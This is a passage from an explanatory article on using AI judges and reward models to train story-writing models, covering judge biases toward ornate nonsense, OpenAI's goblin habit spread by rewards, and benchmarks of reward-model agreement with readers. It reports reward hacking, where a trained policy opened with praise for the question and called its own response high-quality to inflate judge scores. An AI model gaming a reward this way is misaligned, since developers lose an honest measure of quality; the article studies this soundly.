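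The most extreme versions had almost no meaning left. One included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated it highly, and they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even when set to reason through a problem before answering. Nonsense also changed how the models rated arguments, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

The Star gives no average scores or number of repetitions, so we can't tell how large the effect was or how steadily it grew as the text became stranger. The research had not been peer-reviewed at the time. Heilig also asked for ratings of a few sentences, whereas in story training the judge usually sees a whole story and often compares it with another. A phrase that impresses a judge on its own might count for less in a story with an incoherent plot.

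Even so, the experiments directly support the premise about judges. A rater that gives a sentence a high score because of its vocabulary is responding to something that often accompanies literary writing. A model might learn this association because difficult words and surprising images are more common in admired fiction than in instruction manuals, and it can do so without being able to tell when an image works.

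Heilig inferred his claim about GPT-5's training from the resemblance between what GPT-5 writes and what the models rate highly. OpenAI's training rewards for fiction aren't public, and the resemblance could have another cause. A model that learns from its original training text that ornate language is literary will write ornately when asked for literature and also rate ornate writing highly, even if no judge ever trained it. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare the model's stories from before and after training with rewards.

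In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user offers a more mundane explanation, blaming the model's "light nonsense" on a high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The user found that a related model, GPT-5-chat, wrote better with the temperature at zero. A high temperature might explain some odd sentences in GPT-5's stories, but it doesn't explain why the models consistently give nonsense high marks, since random noise should lower a score about as often as it raises one.

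*Dark & Stormy* (2025) compared human entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which rewards deliberately terrible opening sentences, with entries written by several models. The models used more simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia than the humans did. This fits the sceptics' conclusion, but the paper didn't test what caused the difference, and a contest for bad writing invites exaggeration.

*Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, a small study posted on a forum, compared how one person and several models identified physical images that stand for something abstract in 100 scenes. The person found them in 9 scenes, Grok in none, Gemini in about 2, ChatGPT in 40 and Claude in 78. Every model's agreement with the person was close to chance, and the study suggests that an unclear definition is partly to blame. Finding a metaphor isn't the same as rewarding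 it, but a judge that finds metaphors in 78 scenes is unlikely to be reliable about which ones are good.

### Do people have better taste?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, accepts that Heilig found a way to short-circuit a model's judgement. But he told the news agency that he isn't sure people are so different, The Star reports. He thinks almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots, and that we should expect language models to have them too.

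*LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, an essay on literary prizes, provides some support for this. It discusses an award-winning story that the essayist believes a model wrote, partly because it is full of nonsensical metaphors. The judges had praised its "lyrical precision". The essayist concedes that people also write incoherent metaphors, and finds the award more troubling than the suspected deception. The judges made much the same mistake as GPT-5 if a model did write the story, and one that predates language models if a person wrote it.

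Readers don't always expect literature to make sense, either. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a Czech experiment, readers gave modern poems by people an average of 1.61 for making sense and nonsense poems by people 1.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a judge shouldn't mark a text down merely because it is hard to paraphrase. Still, these readers could see that the poems made little sense, whereas Heilig worries that models treat the lack of sense as an achievement.

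Shevlin's reply weakens the claim that AI judges are uniquely gullible, but it does less to show that they are safe to train on. A prize jury reads each entry once, and its members disagree with each other. In a training run, the same judge scores thousands of stories while an algorithm adjusts the writing model after every batch. An AI judge's blind spots can therefore do more damage than a jury's, even if it has no more of them. Shevlin says that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", citing academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

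The sceptics' argument applies to blind spots where the judge's taste differs from readers' taste. If readers enjoy the same ornate metaphors as the judge, a model that learns to write them is giving readers what they want, even if critics object. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People like AI stories better") describes a study in which almost all of about 2,500 adults rated ChatGPT's stories above human-written ones.

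### How the goblins spread

A judge's bad taste matters only if training passes it on to the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward spread a habit nobody had asked for. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first investigated in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't think this looked serious.

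The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had instructions to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

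The instructions could explain part of this, since a playful mentor might well bring up goblins. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared pairs of responses to the same task from its reinforcement learning runs. Only one response in each pair mentioned a goblin or gremlin. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the response with the creature.

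The responses with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, not because they mentioned goblins. As we saw, GRPO can reinforce every token in a successful text equally, so a word becomes more likely if it regularly appears alongside something the judge rewards. This slightly strengthens the sceptics' argument, because a story-writing model could pick up a tic even if the tic itself has no effect on the judge's score.

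OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. For example, if the rate doubled from 4% to 8% with the instructions, it might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% without them. The same network writes both kinds of response, so a change made for one can affect the other. Similarly, a habit that a model learns from rewards for fantasy could appear in its crime fiction.

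Goblins also spread because developers often reuse texts from reinforcement learning as examples for a model to imitate. Some of the well-rewarded texts contained goblins, so the next round of imitation made the model mention them more often. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

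To fix the problem, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered texts with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and that model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the mentions.

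This is good evidence that a model learns whatever earns reward. It isn't direct evidence about AI judges, because OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy scores. A model probably produced them, since no simple program can measure playfulness. But it could have been a reward model trained on people's choices, in which case the goblins may have begun with human raters who found them funny. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The texts were also chatbot responses of every kind, and OpenAI gives no separate results for stories.

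### Great question, excellent answer

Both premises apply to a system from the technology company Ant Group, because its developers know that models did the judging. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained an open Qwen model on tasks that no program can check, including creative and emotional ones. They used more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by models and some by both.

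Early in training, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward rose sharply without any real improvement. The researchers sorted the responses with suspiciously high rewards into recurring patterns and designed a defence specifically against two of them. The two patterns were opening with praise for the user's question and praising the response itself, with remarks such as "This is a high-quality response".

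A judge is supposed to decide whether a response is good, but these judges gave higher rewards when a response included a claim that it was good. Huang and colleagues don't report how much this praise raised the reward or which rubrics were most vulnerable, so we can't tell whether the judges were responding to the claims themselves or just to the confident tone. They describe creative and empathetic tasks as especially prone to reward hacking, but the defence prompt they print is headed "QA task" (question answering), and they don't say whether the praise appeared in stories.

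The scalar-trained policy in Jia and colleagues' experiments similarly tended to praise its own text. In a story, the self-praise could be subtler, such as a last paragraph in which the narrator explains how profound the ending is. This is only a guess, but a filter that looks for the words "this response" wouldn't catch such a paragraph.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a veto. If a separate check finds praise of the question in the first sentence or self-praise anywhere in the text, the response gets a reward of zero, however good the rest is. Otherwise the reward comes from the rubric, in its simplest form as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The system can also reduce the value of further gains on a criterion once a response does well on it, which limits how much reward the policy can get by overdoing one thing.

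In a group-based method like GRPO, a veto strongly discourages a habit while it is still rare. If one response in eight praises itself and gets zero while the other seven get 0.6, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. But if all eight praise themselves, they all get zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore need to catch a habit before most responses show it.

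Huang and colleagues report that the veto prevented the sudden rises in reward and let them train for longer, but they don't publish a run without it for comparison. The veto's rules are also narrow, since a policy could still praise the question in its second sentence. More generally, a rule like this can't be written for an exploit that nobody has anticipated, such as the pigeons. The researchers could write this one only because they had already noticed the praise.

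The paper also unintentionally illustrates how hard style is to judge. One rubric specifies a "plain narrative", with short, simple sentences, restrained emotion, concrete detail and no overly polished prose. Huang and colleagues present a response from a model trained in this way as an example of human-like, less formulaic writing. Asked when it had felt most alive, the model invents a solo trek through the Alps and describes it in ornate prose. Its body is "a symphony of ache", shadows stretch like fingers, and the mountain is "a companion in the act of becoming".

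This response fails by the rubric's own standards. It has the features that Heilig's judges liked and that the rubric was meant to discourage, so a written instruction to value plainness evidently didn't prevent them. The researchers chose this response to show that the method works. It is only one response, and they don't print its score. The trained model did at least tell a story, whereas the untrained model had answered the same question by explaining that it has no personal moments.

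Over the same training, the model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on one automated creative-writing benchmark and from 75.7 to 80.1 on WritingBench. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings on a large scale, which they say standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect. They don't publish the ratings or say which way the two differed, so people may have been more or less impressed than the benchmarks suggest.

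### The missing experiment

Sceptics have evidence that judges can reward empty ornament and that training can spread a rewarded habit. But nobody appears to have published a controlled training run on stories in which the judge's scores keep rising while readers' ratings fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar split in medicine and science, but it compares scores from judges that use a rubric with scores from judges that don't, and involves no readers.

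A convincing experiment would keep the judge fixed and save copies of the policy at regular points in training. Readers would rate stories from each copy without knowing which copy wrote them. The researchers would match the stories for length and include a second policy trained on the same prompts without the judge's rewards, to separate the judge's effect from that of extra training. If the judge's scores climbed while readers' ratings rose and then fell, the result would support the sceptics. If both kept rising, it would count against their argument, at least for that judge and that amount of training.

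The existing human tests are closer to the second result. Annotators preferred the trained models' stories in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues. A model that had learned only to raise its judge's scores shouldn't have won by such margins, so the claim that these rewards teach a model only to please its judge looks wrong for those systems.

The same results also fit a more modest claim, that the model improves but picks up habits readers would come to dislike. Comparing two stories at a time is a poor way to find such habits. Suppose training raises the share of stories with a certain kind of metaphor from 5% to 30%. Someone who reads one story probably won't see the metaphor, and may enjoy it if they do. Someone who reads twenty will see it in about six, up from about one before training. To detect this, researchers would need to give the same readers many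 stories from the same model and ask for their opinions again at the end, which would also show whether the stories had become too alike.

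## The case for judges trained on readers' choices

The third view of AI-judged rewards is that a model can judge stories if it has first learned from readers' choices. Readers have left a huge record of these choices by voting on forums, opening one story and skipping another, and, in the case of editors, crossing out sentences that don't work. People who hold this view accept that an off-the-shelf judge's preferences differ from readers', but they want to correct this through training so they can keep using cheap AI verdicts.

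Training a judge on readers' choices can fail in two ways. Those choices depend on much besides the story, such as how early someone posted it. A model that learns to predict them may also rely on features that merely accompany good writing. Much of the work therefore goes into choosing the training examples.

### Pairs from Reddit votes

On r/WritingPrompts, a story posted within an hour of the prompt has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day, so raw vote counts favor early stories. To build LitBench, Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later.

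Suppose stories A, B, C and D are posted in that order for the same prompt and receive 200, 40, 60 and 12 votes. Of the six possible pairs, only B and C qualify, because C was posted later and still got more votes. A got the most votes, but its pairs are excluded because some of those votes may be due to its head start. The first story posted for a prompt can therefore enter the data only as the rejected one.

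Each story also had to have at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and no more than 2,048 tokens. The winner had to lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose to one with 14 but not to one with 13.

In the pairs that remained, readers preferred the longer story 65% of the time. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until the winner was shorter about as often as it was longer. A policy can easily learn to write more, so it makes sense to keep length out of the reward, even though readers may have had good reasons for liking longer stories, which have more room for character and plot.

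This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later, with test stories averaging 550 words. The best scalar reward model agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs. The best generative one did about as well, though its accuracy fell to 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best zero-shot judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

Training on the votes mattered more than model size. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the voters only 58% of the time as a zero-shot judge, but the winning scalar model was a trained Llama of the same size. Generative reward models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

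The trained models had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on tens of thousands of this forum's verdicts, while the judges had only a prompt, the best of a handful that the researchers wrote by hand. Some of the five-point lead may come from fitting this forum's preferences. Newer judges may also do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025.

### What the filters prevented

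Fein and colleagues also trained a 1B reward model on two less strictly filtered versions of the data. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting times. It levelled off at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that were chosen with posting times taken into account but weren't balanced for length, and that model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Both datasets produced less accurate models than the filtered data did, although they were about 9 and 23 times as large.

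The test pairs went through the same filters, which gives the filtered training data a built-in advantage. The length result still matters because a reward model learned a crude bias from real people's votes, so human labels alone don't make a reward safe.

To find out what else voters favoured, Fein and colleagues trained a small network to find recurring differences between winners and losers, and had a language model describe them. A simple formula based on 32 such features predicted 61.2% of held-out votes. Detailed inner thoughts, self-referential storytelling and dark wit counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building counted against it. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish losers from winners.

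These are mostly qualities of the writing, but they also reflect the kind of story that one forum's users like best. When Fein and colleagues used their reward model to rank GPT-written stories, readers chose the higher-ranked story only about 56% of the time.

### Choosing the best of four

*StoryAlign*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, covers much longer fiction. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items, each with a prompt and four stories. The stories average about 3,000 words. The reward model has to pick the best one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

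The most accurate existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time. The researchers' 8B reward model, StoryReward-Qwen, reached 75.0%, up from 53.5% before its training on story preferences. A second version based on Llama improved from 24.3%, about the level of guessing, to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3.

How much these numbers mean depends on who decided which story was best. For 624 of the prompts, models wrote all four stories. Four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then scored and ranked them. The researchers measured how well two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

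τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Four stories make six pairs. Two rankings that agree on five pairs have a τ of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and two that agree on four have a τ of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. For the 230 prompts where the average τ across the four models was below 0.6, people ranked the stories themselves. For the other 394, annotators checked the models' combined ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.

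Each of the remaining 509 items contains one human-written story from a collection of r/WritingPrompts stories. The researchers assumed that this story was the best of the four and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped another 91 items where the annotators were unsure.

People therefore ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of the benchmark. In the rest they checked an answer that someone had already proposed, and it is easy to accept such an answer when the choice is close. The 509 items also allow a shortcut, because a program that could only recognise human writing would get them all right. If it guessed on the rest of the benchmark, it would score about 59% overall, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%.

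The researchers also tried a common method of prompting a language model to score stories. It picked the labelled winner 94% of the time when models had written all four stories, but only 54% of the time when a person had written the winner. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark was about 76%, slightly above StoryReward-Qwen's score. This suggests that the labels on model-written stories are close to what a language model would have chosen. GPT-4o's 66.3% may also understate what an off-the-shelf judge can do.

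The best-of-n experiment in StoryAlign is more persuasive, because one model wrote all the stories and people ranked them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators independently ranked the 16 stories for each prompt, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The project's annotators were students of English. Each reward model chose one story per prompt, and the researchers compared where those choices placed in the human ranking. StoryReward chose the worse story in fewer than 30% of its comparisons with other reward models.

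Those rivals were mostly weak, since most general-purpose reward models in the study scored below 35% on StoryRMB. A win also shows only that StoryReward's choice ranked above the rival's, and StoryReward's choice could still be some way below the best of the 16.

### What StoryReward learned from

The researchers' training set contains 93,729 pairs from four sources. They describe the pairs as capturing real-world human preferences.

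| Pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | The more widely read of two stories on Douban, a Chinese website | The less widely read one | Readers' behaviour |
| About 30,000 | A story by a person | A model's rewrite of that story | Assumption that the original is better |
| About 10,000 | A model's story, written with a person's version as a guide | A model's story, written without the guide | Assumption that the guide helps |
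| About 48,000 | A story that a larger model preferred or wrote | Another model's story | A model's verdict or size |

Only the first row, about 6% of the pairs, records what readers did, and a readership count shows that people opened a story, not that they liked it. The researchers matched the Douban stories by genre or by the author's column, and GPT-4o afterwards invented a premise that could have led to both stories in a pair.

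The rewrites are the largest group that draws on human writing. The researchers say they deliberately damaged the originals, for example by changing a character's motives or breaking the chain of cause and effect. But none of the prompts they print asks for worse writing. One asks the model to make plain narration more evocative and poetic, and another asks for more inner conflict, so a rewrite is worse than the original only if the model's attempt to improve it fails.

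If it usually does fail, these pairs are well suited to the problem Heilig found, because they teach a reward model to prefer a person's plain sentence to a model's poetic version of it. But the researchers checked this assumption on only 20 samples, and the assumption about guided stories on another 20. Even if all 20 samples in either check had come out as expected, up to about 14% of the corresponding pairs could still have the wrong label.

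At first the researchers used the human-written text itself as the preferred story. They switched to guided stories because the resulting reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine text and little about quality. That explanation can't be quite right as it stands, because a reliable detector of human writing would have scored about 59%. Perhaps the model had learned quirks of the training texts that the benchmark's human stories didn't share.

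To see which sources mattered, the researchers replaced each in turn with pairs in which a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller model's. StoryReward-Qwen's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9% without the rewrites, to 72.8% without the guided stories, and to 73.9% without the readership pairs. The last drop is about a dozen items out of 1,133, which could be due to chance. So the data closest to readers' choices made little measurable difference, though there was much less of it.

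StoryReward-Qwen may also have learned a shortcut. The stories it chose had more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories, by 11.8% on the statistic the researchers used. They think the model may treat this variation, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality. A policy could exploit that by mixing very short sentences with very long ones.

### Learning from editors' changes

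A vote shows which story people preferred but not what was wrong with the other one. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) instead uses edits that trained writers had made to 1,282 paragraphs by language models. Each draft and its revision form a preference pair, with the revision preferred. The two versions share most of their words, so a reward model has to learn from what the editor changed. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10.

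In one draft, the narrator waits in a car during a storm. The editor made several cuts, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. One cut removed a clause that Heilig's judges would probably have liked, in which the rain drums in time with the narrator's heart.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of the paragraphs to train Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM). The best was a small model trained on both the pairs and the scores. They tested it on five sets of comparisons, and Fein and colleagues later tested their Reddit-trained model on the same sets. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

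| Test set | What it compares | WQRM | Reddit-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and models' imitations | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories from the New Yorker and by models, ranked by experts | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP | Models' drafts and edited versions, ranked by professional writers | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and students' imitations | 67.3% | 66.8% |
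| LM Arena | Chatbots' creative writing, chosen by users | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 53.1% |

GPT-4o averaged 40.9% as a zero-shot judge, worse than guessing, largely because it preferred the imitations in the first set. WQRM averaged 74.3%, but only 67.9% without that set. Pangram, which only detects machine-written text, averaged 65.0%, better than any off-the-shelf judge. As in StoryRMB, a model can score fairly well just by recognising human prose.

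Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM with people. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on the experts' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading American creative-writing programmes, ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision that WQRM scored highest. Three of them judged each set.

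WQRM's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing well among the revisions rather than from revision alone. The writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher in 66% of pairs, and in 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than a point. Agreement was strongest for fiction.

The size of the gap between two WQRM scores is useful for training because it indicates how likely a writer is to prefer the higher-scoring text. An individual writer preferred that text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. GRPO would discard much of this information because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores.

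### Two reward models that disagree

WQRM scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, no better than guessing, even though professional writers largely agreed with it and the benchmark is also supposed to represent human preferences.

Length is probably the main reason. WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and StoryRMB's stories are about ten times as long. An editor improving a paragraph removes clichés and sharpens images, but rarely has to fix an incoherent plot. WQRM did worst, at 16.6%, on the items where coherence was the deciding quality, and best, at 31.1%, on those where fluency was. But length can't explain everything, because WQRM scored 80.6% on Art or Artifice, whose stories run to 1,500 words or more.

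The labels may also reward different preferences. StoryRMB's labels often start from language models' scores, whereas WQRM's training labels come from people who were correcting language models' prose. A judge whose preferences match the language models' should do well on the first set and badly on the second, as GPT-4o did.

But this doesn't explain WQRM's performance on the 509 items where a person's story is the right answer. WQRM had almost always picked published authors over models. Here, its score of 24.0% amounts to 272 correct answers, so even if all of them came from this group, it was right on only 53% of these items. Perhaps it had learned to recognise polished literary prose, and amateur stories on Reddit often aren't polished.

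The Reddit-trained model also transferred poorly, scoring near 50% on four of the five sets in the table. Fein and colleagues point out that these sets consist largely of model-written text and edited drafts, while their model learned from whole stories by people. The exception is Style Mimic, the only set written entirely by people. On that set, the Reddit-trained model did as well as one trained on editors' changes at telling award-winning authors' writing from students'. The set has only 150 distinct pairs, but the result suggests that training on forum votes and training on editors' changes teach something in common, which doesn't carry over to other kinds of text.

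This makes Rajendhran and colleagues' worry about reward models becoming outdated more serious. A policy's stories are machine-written from the start, and the Reddit-trained model had no such text in its training data.

### From choosing to training

So far these three reward models have mostly been used to choose among finished texts. None of the three groups (Fein and colleagues, Chakrabarty and colleagues, and the Tsinghua researchers) trained a writing model on its rewards. Choosing tests a reward model less severely than training does, because the writing model never learns what the reward model scores highly.

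RLCS comes closest to the missing experiment, with a judge that learned at least partly from screenwriters and a policy whose stories people preferred. *EvolvR* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a story evaluator on written reasoning matched to scores. Several model personas wrote the reasoning, and the developers filtered it for sound logic. The paper reports that the evaluator beat previous results on three story-evaluation benchmarks and improved a policy's stories when used as the reward. Because the reasoning came from models, EvolvR depends less on people than its benchmark accuracy might suggest.

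### Which readers?

The third view also assumes that readers agree enough for one model to learn from all of them. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to choose between short passages, 100 pairs each, and found minimal agreement among them. A small model that learned from 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and one that learned from just 15 reached about 70%. The best model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%, about the same as a language model that had seen none of the data.

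On average, only three people judged each pair, so replacing one reader could often have reversed the majority. Passages of 150 words also leave out plot, which readers may agree on more. LitBench's labels are more stable because each one reflects at least 24 upvotes, but adding up votes only hides readers' disagreement.

Some of the differences are between groups of readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled which features of a text mattered to individual readers and found two broad profiles. Most lay readers fit one profile, while writing students were split between the two. The paper concludes that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

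A developer who trains a judge on readers' choices has to decide which readers to please. WQRM agreed with professional writers 66% of the time, but did no better than chance on LM Arena, where ordinary users made the choices. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and that their benchmark reflects the consensus of those groups. Training on Reddit votes would push a model towards twists and punchlines, while training on editors' deletions would push it towards restraint.

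## How well judges predict which story readers prefer

The judge has to predict which stories the developer's target readers will prefer. Researchers usually measure this with an agreement rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the story that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, and the best judges of whole stories reach a little under 80%. They still get more than one pair in five wrong, but as we saw, training can tolerate a judge's mistakes if they are random.

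### What an agreement rate means for training

The RLCS judge agreed with screenwriters on 68% of pairs. Suppose a judge like it gives +1 to the story it picks and −1 to the other. The better story gets +1 in 68% of comparisons and −1 in 32%, so its average reward is

0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36

A perfect judge would give the better story an average score of 1, and a coin toss would give it 0. This judge would give it about a third, so each comparison provides about a third of the possible signal. More comparisons can make up for the rest if the judge's errors are random. For example, suppose the better story in each of nine pairs is better because its ending is well prepared. The judge has an 87% chance of picking the well-prepared ending in most of those pairs. With 101 such pairs, the chance rises above 99.9%.

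Systematic errors behave differently. Imagine 100 pairs of stories. In 64 of them, the two stories are equally ornate. In the other 36, one story is more ornate, and readers prefer the plainer one 32 times. Now take two judges who are both right on 68 of the 100 pairs:

- The first makes random errors everywhere. Among the 36 pairs, it picks the plainer story about 23 times, so a policy trained on its verdicts slowly learns to write more plainly, as readers would like.
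- The second is always right about the 64 pairs and always picks the more ornate story in the other 36. A policy trained on its verdicts learns to write ornately, and further training strengthens the habit.

These judges would get the same score on a benchmark, because an agreement rate measures only how often a judge is wrong. We need to look at the errors themselves to know what a policy would learn from them.

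The rate also depends on how researchers count readers' choices. If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, a judge that picks A agrees with the majority but with only 70% of individual readers. The same judge will therefore usually have a lower rate against individual votes than against a majority or a sum of many votes.

### Testing judges on taste alone

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well judges do when neither text has obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, grouped into eight genres that include fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and functional documents such as CVs. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

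Trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative work as good as published writing. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. The result, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

| Scorer | Number of models | Average agreement | Lowest and highest result in one language |
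|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Zero-shot judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Generative reward models that reason in writing | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that ordinary (scalar) reward models have mostly learned to detect errors and can't recognise good writing once the errors are gone. They contrast these models' score of 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models. But the first figure is an average over four models and two languages, while the second is one model's English score. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Using averages for both types reduces the gap from 29 points to 12.

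The averages for scalar models and zero-shot judges also hide large differences between individual models. These differences matter more than the averages because a developer chooses one judge. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, agreed with the annotators on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain. Among the zero-shot judges, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed on 68.7% of the English pairs and OpenAI's o3 on 48.1%.

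One of the eight scalar results is probably a mistaken copy of another. Nvidia's AceMath-7B and a 27B model from Skywork have the same average, standard deviation and scores in seven of the eight genres in English. They differ only on functional documents, where they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Two models of different sizes from different developers are very unlikely to match so closely. Without the duplicate, the scalar average is 53.5%, so the general result still holds. The claim that larger scalar models do no better is less certain, because the Skywork model is the only large one in the comparison.

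The preferred texts are also longer on average, although Ying and colleagues describe the two texts in each pair as matched for length. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this difference, since the medians are 962 and 792. In Chinese, the preferred texts average 28% longer. A judge that simply picked the longer text might therefore beat 50%, though we'd need the lengths within each pair to know by how much. Some of the 81.8% could come from a preference for longer texts.

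### Where the judges went wrong together

Ying and colleagues also stress how much one model's accuracy varies between genres, but some of this variation is chance. Almost every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs. The scalar scores range from 18.2% (2 of 11 correct) to 81.8% (9 of 11). Random guessing on 11 pairs would typically give a score about 15 points away from 50%.

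The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss. Of the 14 zero-shot judges, 13 scored below 50%, with an average of 32%. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 23 pairs, and three judges agreed with the annotators on only 4 of them. If the judges had been guessing independently, about half would have scored above 50%. They must share some preference that the annotators don't have, so a policy trained on their verdicts would write scripts that the annotators liked less. With so few pairs, a handful of unusual scripts could have caused this, but more comparisons can't correct a shared preference.

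Part of the disagreement may come from the annotators' guidelines, which call for marking down needlessly ornate sentences and out-of-place technical words such as "quantum". Heilig found that OpenAI's models gave high marks to text full of such words.

The 14 judges averaged 53% on English fiction, close to their overall result, and 66% on Chinese fiction, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80%. Different annotators scored the two languages, and the Chinese prompts followed Chinese genre conventions, so we can't tell whether the judges are better at judging Chinese fiction or just had easier pairs. Still, the higher Chinese figure suggests that the benchmark's overall average may not show how accurate AI judges are on stories.

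### Newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2025. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of research reports, surveys and other long texts. Its creative-writing part is a sample from WritingPreferenceBench, apparently of 263 pairs, so it shows how newer judges perform but isn't an independent check on the older result.

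The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first text is right once and wrong once on every pair, so it scores 50%. This lets us calculate how often each judge was right when its choice didn't depend on the order. For example, GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the order was swapped on 46% of pairs, which contribute 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 to its overall accuracy of 0.527. The remaining 0.297 comes from the other 54% of pairs, so it was right on 0.297/0.54 = 55% of them. The last column of the table gives this figure for every judge, assuming each one always gave a valid choice.

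| Judge | Agreement with annotators | Pairs where the choice changed with the order | Agreement on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
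| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

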